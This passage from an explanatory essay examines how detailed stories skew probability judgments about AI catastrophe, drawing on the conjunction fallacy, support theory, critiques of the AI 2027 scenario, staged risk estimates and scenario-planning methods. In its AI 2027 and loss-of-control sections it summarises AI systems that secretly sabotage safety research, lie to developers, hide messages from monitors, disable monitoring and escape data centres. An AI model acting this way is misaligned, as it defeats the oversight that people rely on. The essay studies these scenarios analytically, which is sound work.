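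The criticism is a strong defence of the students' reasoning, but it is less reassuring for anyone who relies on their answers. An official who says that a detailed AI scenario is "more probable" than the general danger may only mean that it is more coherent. If a colleague then takes her literally when dividing a budget between risks, the budget will be wrong.

In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), Kahneman and Tversky replied that frequency estimates can also be heavily biased. They argued that people who see both descriptions may notice how the groups overlap, so a fair test should show each description to different people. Hertwig objected that "bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone who is either, just as inviting "friends and colleagues" to a party means inviting both groups. He found that students put the number of "bank tellers and active feminists" at 337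 in 1,000, but the number of bank tellers "who are" active feminists at only 125.

The opponents then agreed to run experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) compared the ambiguous "and" with the clearer "and are", as in "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Different people judged each description. Some also judged filler items, which were other categories such as teachers. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 1,032 people online. The table shows the average estimates of how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description.

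| Test | Filler items | Bank tellers | With "and" | With "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, first | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, second | 0 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, third | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 0 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

In the first and third tests, people gave higher numbers for the conjunction with either wording, as Kahneman had predicted. In the second, the effect vanished with "and are", as Hertwig had predicted. Nobody had expected the filler items to matter so much. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one of several causes, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions lead people to reason more carefully. The later, much larger experiment used no filler items, and the clearer wording made no difference, which counts against ambiguity as an explanation of the effect in Linda's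 case.

Chandrashekar and colleagues also tested a second character from the joint experiments, a rebellious artist called James, and found no effect. People estimated that 18.4 of 100 men like him were Republicans and about 15 were Republican artists. James may have been less likely to produce the error because people saw a smaller difference between the two categories. They estimated that feminists outnumbered bank tellers by about 49 among 100 women like Linda, but the gap between artists and Republicans among 100 men like James was only about 18.

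So Yudkowsky goes too far when he writes that the fallacy has survived every experimental test meant to disprove it. The fallacy is common, but it depends on the content and the question. Other remedies have had modest results. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023) combined studies with 3,276 participants and found that paying people for correct answers raised the odds of a correct answer by 40%, which the review counts as a small effect. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, found that thinking aloud reduced errors about people's characters but not about draws of coloured poker chips. In Hertwig and Gigerenzer's experiments, thinking aloud on its own barely changed the error rate.

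### Stories in court and explained outcomes

The Linda and Poland examples are at most a few sentences long. Evidence about longer stories comes mainly from research on juries. In their story model, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors arrange the evidence into a story of what happened, rather than weighing each piece separately, and then choose the verdict that best fits the story. According to the model, a story convinces jurors when it covers the evidence, is coherent and has no obvious alternative.

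Pennington and Hastie tested this in 1988 with mock jurors in a murder case. They presented each side's evidence either in the order of the events or in the order witnesses had testified, which scattered parts of the story across the trial. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's followed the order of testimony, 78% of jurors voted to convict. When the researchers swapped the arrangements, 31% did. The jurors had the same evidence in both cases, but its order changed how easily they could turn each side's evidence into a story.

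Lawyers seem to know that a detailed, coherent story can be more convincing than a more probable one. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, whom Yudkowsky quotes, observed that they avoid telling a jury that any one of several things could have happened, even though that claim is more probable than a single detailed account. Tversky and Kahneman point out that an attorney who guesses at an unknown motive or method may strengthen a case by making it more coherent, although the guess can only make the account less probable.

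People can also make a story more convincing to themselves. In a 1991 review of experiments, the psychologist Derek Koehler concluded that people become more confident in an outcome after explaining or imagining it. He suggested that explaining an outcome requires people to treat it as true for a while, which leads them to notice evidence that fits it, read ambiguous evidence in its favour and stop looking for alternatives, and that some of this persists when they later judge how likely it is. This may partly explain why Connell's students accepted far more odd stories after inventing causes for them.

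Koehler's account also suggests a remedy, explaining a different outcome as well. Workshop participants who spend an afternoon working out how an AI takeover would unfold could spend another working out how an attempt from the same starting point would fail. It is unknown whether this would improve their estimates, and scenario planners have little evidence of their own to draw on. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) report in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that there are at least twenty-three approaches to building scenarios and that researchers have tested few of them for effectiveness.

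### Listing the ways something could happen

Detail can also raise a probability estimate without adding any conditions. "Death in an accident" and "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" describe the same event, but people tend to judge the second more probable. Listing the specific ways an event could happen is called unpacking.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a theory of judgment on this observation. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some degree of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

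P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s is the support for each. Suppose someone gives "an accident" a support of 2 and the alternative a support of 8, which makes the judged probability 20%. If a list reminds her of accidents she had overlooked and support rises to 4, the probability rises to 33%. If the list instead adds 4 to the support for the alternative, the probability falls to 14%. Nothing in the world has changed in either case.

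Doctors show the same pattern. In one experiment, physicians read about a young woman who had come to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", giving the last option 50% on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, before "none of the above". Their estimates for those three and "none of the above" added up to 69%, although together these options covered the same illnesses as the first group's "none of the above". The first group had evidently not given full weight to unlisted illnesses, even though they knew about appendicitis.

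The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found that after experts worked through scenarios of political futures in detail, such as Canada holding together or breaking up, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. Experts who drew on many ideas were more prone to this than those who saw the world through one big idea, perhaps because they could find something convincing in every story.

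Rescaling probabilities so that they add up to 100% doesn't necessarily correct them. Suppose an expert gives three mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40%, for a total of 150%. Dividing each by 1.5 gives 40%, 33% and 27%. But this corrects the estimates only if all three were inflated in the same proportion. If the story for one outcome was better told than the others, that outcome's share is still too high.

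The psychologist Steven Sloman and colleagues showed in 2004 that unpacking can also lower estimates when the list contains unusual examples. People who judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" gave it a lower probability than people who judged death from disease. The unusual examples seem to have drawn attention away from heart disease and cancer, which most people think of first. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found another departure from support theory. The theory implies that a person's probabilities for an outcome and its opposite add up to 1, but in their experiments the totals were sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

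### Detailed paths and general dangers from AI

These experiments suggest that audiences can overestimate the probability of a detailed path to an AI catastrophe. A month-by-month scenario such as *AI 2027* gives each event a cause, which makes the event easier to accept. Yudkowsky notes that people tend to overestimate the chance that seven events, each with a probability of 90%, will all happen. If the events are independent, that chance is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. A reader who finds every step of a takeover scenario very likely may not notice that the whole scenario is much less likely.

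Stating a motive may add more plausibility to a takeover scenario than to a misuse scenario. Few listeners need to be told why a terrorist would want to kill people, but many cannot think of a reason why software would try to stop its developers from switching it off. A scenario could explain that the system needs to keep running to finish its task. Tversky and Kahneman found that this kind of motive, which makes sense but had not occurred to the audience, was the most effective. No one appears to have tested this with AI stories, and the effect could be weaker for listeners who reject the idea that software has goals.

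Detail makes reassuring stories more convincing too. Yudkowsky warns about arguments that a danger is harmless because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one of them could be fatal. Suppose a company says that its tests will detect a dangerous model, its managers will then act on the results, and its engineers will be able to shut the model down. The plan needs all three to hold, so each added step is another way for it to fail. But if the company lists independent safeguards, any one of which would be enough, each addition makes a disaster less likely. Listeners therefore have to work out which kind of list they are hearing.

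A general phrase such as "loss of control" has the opposite problem. It covers an AI system that copies itself to outside computers, one that disables the software monitoring it, and officials who hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. The phrase is a disjunction, a claim that at least one of several things happens. Adding another route cannot lower its probability. If seven independent routes each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. According to Yudkowsky, people usually underestimate the probability of disjunctions.

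People also spend money in line with these judgments. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which business students about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. Those offered cover for the flight home would pay $17.19 on average, compared with $7.44 for those offered cover for the entire trip. A government could similarly spend more on defending against one vivid AI attack than on emergency services that would help after any attack.

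A speaker who lists ways humans could lose control of AI will probably raise the audience's estimate of the risk, although a list of strange ones could lower it. If the estimate rises from 2% to 6%, the increase alone doesn't show whether the audience had overlooked real dangers before or the list led them to give remote ones too much weight.

A listener who gives a detailed takeover scenario a 5% chance and a takeover of any kind a 3% chance has violated the conjunction rule, because the detailed scenario is one kind of takeover. She can fix this by lowering the first number or raising the second, but she needs evidence about AI to know which to change.

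## How likely a story is compared with the outcome it illustrates

A detailed scenario is only one way of reaching its outcome, so it can be far less likely than the outcome. Readers who overlook this may treat a lifelike story as evidence that the outcome will happen, or treat the story's unlikely details as evidence that it won't. Both mistakes are easy to make with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario that follows AI development month by month until human extinction.

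### One path with two endings

The scenario, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as it automates its own research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 has sped up the company's progress on algorithms by 50%. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the next model, Agent-2, and the race between the two countries tightens. A month later, OpenBrain has Agent-3, which writes code better than any human and reasons largely in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that people cannot read. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are making a year's worth of progress every week.

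Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it, and it secretly sabotages research that might expose this. OpenBrain's safety team finds suspicious signs but no proof. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using the system while a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

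In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and the successor wins over politicians and generals by giving them excellent advice. American and Chinese AI systems then negotiate a peace deal that secretly benefits them. In mid-2030, the joint system the deal creates kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers catch copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies, shut it down and build models that reason in readable English. Humans keep control, but the few people who command the AI systems hold the real power.

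AI 2027 presents its scenario as a best guess, but also as "one of many possible futures". At publication, the team thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match humans across the board, though their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland said on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, knowing that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. For example, they had to give the AI systems a particular goal, and he recalls thinking that the one they chose had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

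A realistic scenario has to contain some unlikely events, so picking the most likely event at every step would not have made the story realistic either. Lifland's example is a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who always chooses the more likely option will leave it out, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

According to Lifland, the team wrote two endings partly so that readers would not overestimate how sure the team was of disaster. They also tried to write a good ending in which humanity takes much longer than a few months to make AI safe, but they could not make its politics seem realistic. Such a future may well be unlikely, but a few writers' failure to imagine it is limited evidence of that, just as the ease of imagining a future is limited evidence that it is likely.

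### Eight longshots

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, describes the scenario as an effective work of fiction that rests on a series of longshots. If one of them arrives late, he argues, the whole timeline moves back, and if one never arrives, the scenario falls apart. To show how fast longshots compound, he supposes that the race ending needs eight critical conditions. He gives each a 5% chance, which he considers very generous, and treats them as independent for simplicity:

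0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹

That is about 4 chances in 100 billion. He concludes that he is vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

The multiplication is correct, but it gives the probability of one exact story under assumptions chosen for illustration. Marcus never lists the eight conditions. He also says he cannot promise that human-level AI won't arrive within ten years, and he worries that people could use it to cause mayhem even if machines never go rogue. A reader who remembers only the asteroid could easily miss these concerns.

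The same method would rule out the slowdown ending. That ending requires a theft, a leak, a narrow vote, a new training method that works and a treaty, and assigning 5% to each of eight such conditions would make it just as improbable as the race ending. Humans will either keep control or lose it, so those two outcomes cannot both have negligible probability. Nearly every exact story about the next five years, including the one that will come true, is extremely improbable.

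A delay also counts more against the story than against the outcome. The blog post *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026) judges the scenario unlikely as told, then proposes adding twenty years and asks whether readers feel much better. It also describes the basic elements as "all individually plausible", but that does not make them likely to occur together.

Some of Marcus's other objections do bear on the outcome. He complains that the scenario never explains how OpenBrain builds each new model. Agent-2 improves by training on AI-generated data. He points out that this works well in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to check such data about a war or a trade dispute. If he is right, very capable AI is further off in every scenario that relies on this method, whatever its other details.

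### Linked steps and alternative routes

The figure of 4 in 100 billion depends heavily on independence. If eight conditions each have a 5% chance, the chance of all eight can be anything from 0 to 5%, depending on how they are linked. It reaches 5% if they stand or fall together. For more than two events, the multiplication rule becomes

P(A and B and C and …) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × …

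The steps in *AI 2027* are linked because each model helps to build the next. Once Agent-3 had taken over OpenBrain's coding, something like Agent-4 would be more likely than before. Links can also make later steps less likely. For example, a model that sabotages research might frighten officials into stopping, as it does in the slowdown ending.

The table shows how much these assumptions matter. The numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the risk from AI.

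| Assumption | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight independent steps at 5% | 0.05⁸ | 0.0000000039% |
| Eight independent steps at 50% | 0.5⁸ | 0.4% |
| First step at 5%, then seven at 90%, each given the steps before it | 0.05 × 0.9⁷ | 2.4% |
| First step at 50%, then seven at 90%, each given the steps before it | 0.5 × 0.9⁷ | 24% |
| At least one of ten independent routes at 3% each | 1 − 0.97¹⁰ | 26% |

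A reader who gives the first step only a 5% chance can still get a total about 600 million times higher than the first row's if they think each step makes the next one likely. In the last row, each route is unlikely, but the outcome needs only one of them to happen.

AI 2027 mentions several alternative routes. If neuralese never catches on, models might think in some other language that humans cannot follow, or learn to hide messages in innocent-looking English. AI 2027 considers it very plausible that Agent-4's sabotage would never come to light, and less likely that an AI system would escape from its data centre. Lifland told AXRP that human defeat is overdetermined once misaligned systems run everything, and that the biological weapons are just the mechanism the team picked.

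Some technical details do affect the outcome, however. One is whether people can read the AI systems' reasoning, though the name "neuralese" is incidental. "AI 2027" says that if the first AI systems to automate research still reason in honest English, humans will notice misalignment much more easily, and the story will be importantly different and more optimistic.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

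Yudkowsky, who warned about the pull of detailed stories, also warns against dismissing them by multiplying together a probability for each stage. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he gives an example from American politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chances at 74%.

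Yudkowsky finds three errors in how people usually estimate a scenario's likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They judge the later stages by what they believe today, when they should imagine a world in which every earlier stage has happened. They overlook other routes to the outcome, so a stage they treat as necessary may be optional. They also avoid extreme probabilities such as 95%, so anyone who lists enough stages can push the product towards zero.

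A small model shows how the first error works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage with probability 0.9, and a 90% chance that he is weak and passes each with probability 0.4. His chance at the first stage is 45%. Multiplying 45% by itself six times gives 0.8%, but his real chance of passing all six is

0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 5.7%

The simple product is too low by a factor of about seven, because each success is evidence that the candidate is strong. Four successes raise the probability that he is strong from 10% to 74%. Someone could therefore reasonably give him less than a 6% chance of passing all six stages at the start, and about a 64% chance once he has passed four. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* makes a similar point about Silver, who may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance. His more likely mistake was to imply that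 Trump would still have only even odds at each remaining stage after winning the first four.

AI scenarios may have a similar hidden factor. Many steps of *AI 2027* become likely together if AI research turns out to be easy to automate, and most of them fail if it is hard. Readers in December 2026 can also replace their estimates for the steps dated 2025 and 2026 with what happened, which gives them reason to revise their estimates for the later steps.

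The third error is easy to check for. If a reader gives a step a 60% chance and then splits it into two equally likely parts that must both happen, she must give each part about 77%, since 0.77 × 0.77 is about 0.6. If she gives each part 60%, her estimate for the whole step falls to 36%, although she has learned nothing new.

Van Gelder (2016), in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may also help explain the opposite mistake, failing to multiply the probabilities of independent events. One possible explanation is that the steps in everyday chains of events are usually linked, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would often mislead people.

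Long chains deserve doubt, and calling something a fallacy can become a way to avoid that doubt. Yudkowsky's second target was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's staged estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made every stage conditional on the ones before it and had said so in a footnote. He knew of no serious alternative route. He also said he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the overall probability had been high enough.

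Kaufman concedes that it is hard to fully imagine a surprising success. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explains why. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did, it would probably be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, in which case most of the later obstacles would be smaller too.

Even so, Kaufman defends the method in general. Businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the share who complete each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the final figure. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters broke events into stages all the time. Neither Kaufman nor Yudkowsky had more than a handful of examples, so it is unclear how often the method helps.

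Another commenter noticed that the name is ambiguous. It could mean that using several stages is itself a mistake, or that people who use them tend to make the three errors. Only the second claim is defensible, and it requires the critic to point to an error. Someone who thinks a takeover estimate is too low should say which step's probability is too low given the earlier steps, or name the missing route. Otherwise, people could use the same charge to defend any chain, including a conspiracy theory with thirty steps.

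Lists of routes can mislead in the same way. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes produces a very large total. If the ten routes in the table really have a 1% chance each, the total is under 10%, not 26%. The routes may also share a requirement. Suppose all ten need AI far beyond human ability, and the chance of that is 20%. Each route could still have a 3% chance overall, but the chance of at least one happening would be about 16% if the routes are otherwise independent, and at most 20% in any case.

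### Premises, routes and survival stories

A staged argument doesn't have to be as detailed as a novel. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the worry about takeover into six premises, each conditional on those before it. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand how power works.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them.
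3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause great harm, such as over $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

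Carlsmith put the probability that all six of his premises are true at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to over 10% in May 2022. The race ending of *AI 2027* would satisfy all six, but so would many other stories without OpenBrain, theft or biological weapons. His estimate can therefore be much higher than any sensible estimate for a single story.

He called his estimate "highly-unstable", and small changes in the probabilities of its premises do change it a lot. Six premises multiply to 5% if each has a probability of about 61%, and to 10% if each has a probability of about 68%. Few people could defend choosing one of those probabilities over the other, yet the seven-point difference doubles the estimated risk.

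Nate Soares, another researcher on AI risk, has criticised this way of estimating risk for reasons similar to Yudkowsky's. People using it can treat optional stages as required, and can easily adjust too little for the success of earlier stages. The second premise could be optional, for example, because someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith had anticipated trouble with multi-step arguments and added an appendix to guard against it. How much the criticism should raise his total depends on how likely the omitted routes are, and curiosity alone seems unlikely to add much when companies have such strong commercial reasons to build capable AI.

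In a 2018 chapter on "disjunctive scenarios", Kaj Sotala set out several ways an AI system could gain enough power to cause a catastrophe, so that refuting one would not refute the others. This approach accounts for routes that a single story leaves out, but listing them can lead readers to overestimate how likely a catastrophe is.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, instead considers four ways humanity could survive. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and AI never becomes extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Under alignment, AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity. Under oversight, people can reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy humanity. Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the risk is found by multiplying the chance that each one fails,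 given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows this risk for five imaginary people, along with the chance each gives to every survival story if the earlier ones fail.

| Imaginary person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
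| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability for each story is one-ninth of the optimist's, but the pessimist's estimated risk of destruction is 6,561 times higher. Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who gives each story a chance of between 5% and 25%. They report a risk of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ is about 0.32.

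The main argument is that a low estimate of the risk requires confidence that something specific will prevent catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful. To keep the risk below 5%, she must still believe that, if it did, alignment or oversight would save humanity more than 75% of the time. It is useful to ask anyone who dismisses a takeover story as far-fetched how humans would stay in charge, because that story may be just as speculative.

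But multiplying probabilities causes problems for this method too. Destruction requires every survival story to fail, so adding a fifth story with a 50% chance would cut the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to about 3%. Leaving out a survival story therefore makes the risk look too high, just as leaving out a route to takeover makes it look too low. Cappelen and colleagues mention a few other survival stories, such as rival AI systems restraining each other, and accept that one could add a category for the rest. They also assume that extremely powerful AI destroys humanity unless something prevents it, which many sceptics would dispute.

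### From a story to an estimate

A reader who wants to know what a scenario implies about risk should first specify the outcome and a date. Carlsmith's total covers humanity's permanent loss of power by 2070. The total from Cappelen and colleagues isn't directly comparable, because it covers the next few thousand years and counts near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, but not the loss of political control alone.

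If the outcome is that AI systems permanently seize power from humans by 2050, a reader can separate the steps this requires from the story's other details by crossing out each event in *AI 2027* in turn and asking whether a takeover could still happen. It could happen without OpenBrain, the leak or the 6–4 vote. It could also happen without the Chinese theft, but the theft puts pressure on the committee, so the reader should consider that kind of pressure when estimating whether people would stop a dangerous system. The three steps that remain are that someone builds AI capable of taking over, its goals conflict with human control, and people fail to stop it.

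She then estimates each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. She might give the first 60% and the second 40%. For the third, she must picture a world that already contains a capable, misaligned system, with whatever warnings and safeguards would exist by then. People could fail because they never detect the problem, or because they detect it and carry on regardless, as the committee does in the race ending. If she puts the chance that they never detect it at 10%, and the chance that they carry on if they do detect it at 20%, the chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%. The probability of all three steps is then 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.28, or about 7%.

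Finally, she adds routes that her steps leave out. For example, a general might order an obedient AI system to seize power for him and then lose control of the system. If she thinks such routes together have a 2% chance and do not overlap with the first route, her total rises to about 9%. She should not add a terrorist attack with a pathogen that AI helped to design, because that is a different outcome and needs its own estimate.

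## How scenario exercises screen out abrupt change

Governments and companies that plan with scenarios usually choose a handful from many possibilities, and they drop some of the others because they seem implausible. This screening happens before most of the audience sees any scenarios, so most readers can't estimate the likelihood of the ones that were dropped. Critics argue that the screening tends to remove discontinuities, which are abrupt changes that break with past trends or have no close precedent. An AI takeover or a sudden leap in what AI can do would be a discontinuity.

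### Where plausibility enters the method

The standard way of building scenarios in many fields is a workshop method called Intuitive Logics. Its procedure varies. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, report published versions with anything from five steps to fifteen or more. The version that Derbyshire and colleagues describe has eight stages:

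1. The group agrees on an issue, such as how a government should prepare for AI by 2035.
2. It lists the driving forces that could affect the issue.
3. It joins related forces into clusters and draws each cluster as a diagram of causes and effects that leads to one outcome.
4. For each cluster, it picks the two "most extreme, yet still plausible" outcomes.
5. It ranks the clusters by uncertainty and impact, and keeps the top two.
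6. It crosses the two pairs of outcomes in a grid, which gives four combinations.
7. It notes what the world would be like in each quarter of the grid.
8. It writes a story that explains how each of these worlds came about.

Stage 4 limits everything after it. Suppose one cluster's outcome is the share of office work that AI does unaided in 2035, and the group settles on 20% and 60% as the plausible extremes. Each of the four scenarios then uses one of those two figures. The later stages add detail, but nobody has a reason to write about a world in which AI does 95% of office work and most AI research as well.

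Other abrupt changes can be left out even if the group considers a wide range of values. For example, no level of office automation represents an AI system that hides its goals from its developers. The scenarios would include such a system only if it had its own cluster and that cluster ranked in the top two.

The group also has to agree on what counts as plausible. Wright and colleagues call plausibility in this method "socially-negotiated", meaning that it reflects what the participants together find broadly reasonable. Negotiation can correct one person's blind spot, but the basic method does nothing to offset differences in status. Analysts may have to give their views in front of their directors, and Wright and colleagues warn that junior staff may keep unpopular opinions to themselves.

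Facilitators can try to counter this screening by inviting "remarkable people", outsiders with unconventional but well-informed views, or by asking one subgroup to play devil's advocate against another's storyline. In a 1989 study, groups that used this kind of structured conflict rated their decisions more highly than groups that simply sought consensus. However, those were the participants' own ratings, and a devil's advocate could just as easily persuade a group to drop the strangest storyline as to keep it.

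### Why abrupt changes get lost

Derbyshire and colleagues argue that asking people for plausible extremes pulls their thinking back towards the past, because people judge plausibility largely by fit with what they already know. Advocates of scenario planning had hoped that asking for plausibility would instead free people to consider futures without precedent. Derbyshire and colleagues cite a 2005 paper on discontinuity by van Notten, Sleegers and van Asselt as an early example of doubts about this.

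Consistency checks can also screen out abrupt change. Planners often ask which outcomes could occur together and delete the combinations that seem contradictory. A few are contradictory, since nobody can use a system that nobody can access. Many others conflict only with how things work now. For example, fast economic growth and mass unemployment rarely occur together, so a group might well delete that pair, but they could occur together if machines did most of the work. Abrupt change often alters the kind of relationship that planners assume will stay the same when they run these checks.

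The scenarios that survive also gain an advantage because, as Wright and colleagues point out, writing a storyline can make participants too confident that it will happen. Having several storylines may limit this overconfidence, since each offers a different chain of causes, but the group writes no storyline for a future it deleted at stage 4.

One proposed remedy is to look for more kinds of cause. In the basic method, groups look for events that cause other events. Derbyshire and Wright, in work that Wright and colleagues summarise, suggest that groups also look for step changes, such as water turning to ice when it gets cold enough. Someone who had only ever watched water cool from 20°C to 5°C would have no reason to expect ice. In an AI exercise, participants could ask whether any driving force has a similar threshold. One candidate is the point at which AI can do most of the work of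 improving AI.

The best-known success of scenario planning, at the oil company Shell, is evidence against the critics' view that scenario exercises screen out abrupt change. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* recounts how Shell turned to scenarios because its forecasting models were of little use when trends broke. Its planners identified an oil crisis as plausible before the crises of the 1970s, and the company cut capacity in time to gain an advantage over its rivals. The planners relied on plausibility and deliberately gave no probabilities, because participants lost interest in any future given a low probability, however damaging it might be.

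A plausibility-based method can therefore catch an abrupt change. It is hard to tell from Shell's example how often this happens because, as Wright and colleagues note, practitioners mostly publish their successes. The oil crisis was also a fairly easy case. It broke a trend, but the governments and producers who caused it acted on motives that planners already understood. An AI takeover would have a much less familiar cause.

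### Measuring disbelief

Derbyshire looks to the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who developed an alternative to probability in the 1940s and 1950s, for a theory behind Shell's practice. Shackle proposed that people considering a future outcome should ask how surprised they would be if it happened. The answer, which he called potential surprise, runs from zero for an outcome that seems perfectly possible to a maximum for one that seems impossible.

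The main attraction of potential surprise ratings is that they don't have to add up to a fixed total. Suppose a planner gives slow, steady and fast AI progress probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A colleague points out that a worldwide ban could stop progress altogether, and the planner gives this a 10% chance. The other three must now share 90%, so they might fall to 45%, 27% and 18%, although the planner has learned nothing that makes any of them harder to achieve. If she had instead rated how much each would surprise her, at 0, 2 and 5 out of 10, she could rate the ban at 6 without changing the other ratings.

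Shackle thought this mattered because nobody can list every possible outcome of a major decision. Someone who prefers probabilities can reply that the planner's first three figures were too high because they left no room for anything she had overlooked, and that she could have reserved 10% for "something else" from the start. Shackle dismissed this category as just an admission that the list was incomplete. Derbyshire and colleagues add that it doesn't tell anyone what to prepare for. That is true, but reserving 10% for the unknown at least gives the planner a reason to pay for general precautions, such as backup systems useful in many kinds of emergency.

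Shackle's theory also describes how people choose between strategies. For each strategy, a person picks the gain and the loss that hold her attention most, given their size and how surprising they would be. She then compares the pairs and chooses the strategy with the trade-off she likes best. Derbyshire sees a close match between this theory and Intuitive Logics, which also focuses on extreme but plausible outcomes.

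Shackle's theory makes it easy to add a strange outcome to the list, but does little to make people take it seriously. As Derbyshire describes it, a person rates her surprise according to how she sees the world today, even if she might see it differently by the time the event happens. If her idea of AI comes from a chatbot that gets dates wrong, she will put a takeover near the top of her surprise scale, and a loss that seems almost impossible will rarely hold her attention. The theory therefore supports plausibility as an alternative to probability, but it doesn't answer the objection that plausibility depends on present beliefs.

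### "Probable", "plausible" and "surprising"

Eight years after his paper on Shackle, Derbyshire and four co-authors tested a simpler way to use surprise. If the word "plausible" limits the outcomes people suggest at stage 4, planners could ask for surprising outcomes instead.

Derbyshire and colleagues recruited 264 graduates online in 2021. Each person saw one diagram of the forces behind Covid deaths in England and another for UK house prices, one simple and the other complex, along with the latest figures (2,989 deaths a month and a median price of £264,244). They gave a high and a low value for deaths about six months later and for house prices a year later. One group gave "probable" values, another "plausible" values and the third "surprising" values. The table shows the average gap between the high and low values.

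| Prompt | Covid deaths, simple diagram | Covid deaths, complex diagram | House prices, simple diagram | House prices, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 5,123 | 5,172 | £66,413 | £85,378 |
| Plausible | 4,032 | 10,739 | £100,123 | £82,857 |
| Surprising | 39,935 | 10,120 | £174,251 | £212,619 |

The effect size d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The word "surprising" produced wider ranges than "plausible" for both house prices (d = 0.66) and Covid deaths (d = 0.29). "Plausible" produced slightly wider ranges than "probable" for house prices (d = 0.27), but the two did not differ reliably for Covid deaths. The complexity of the diagram made no reliable difference.

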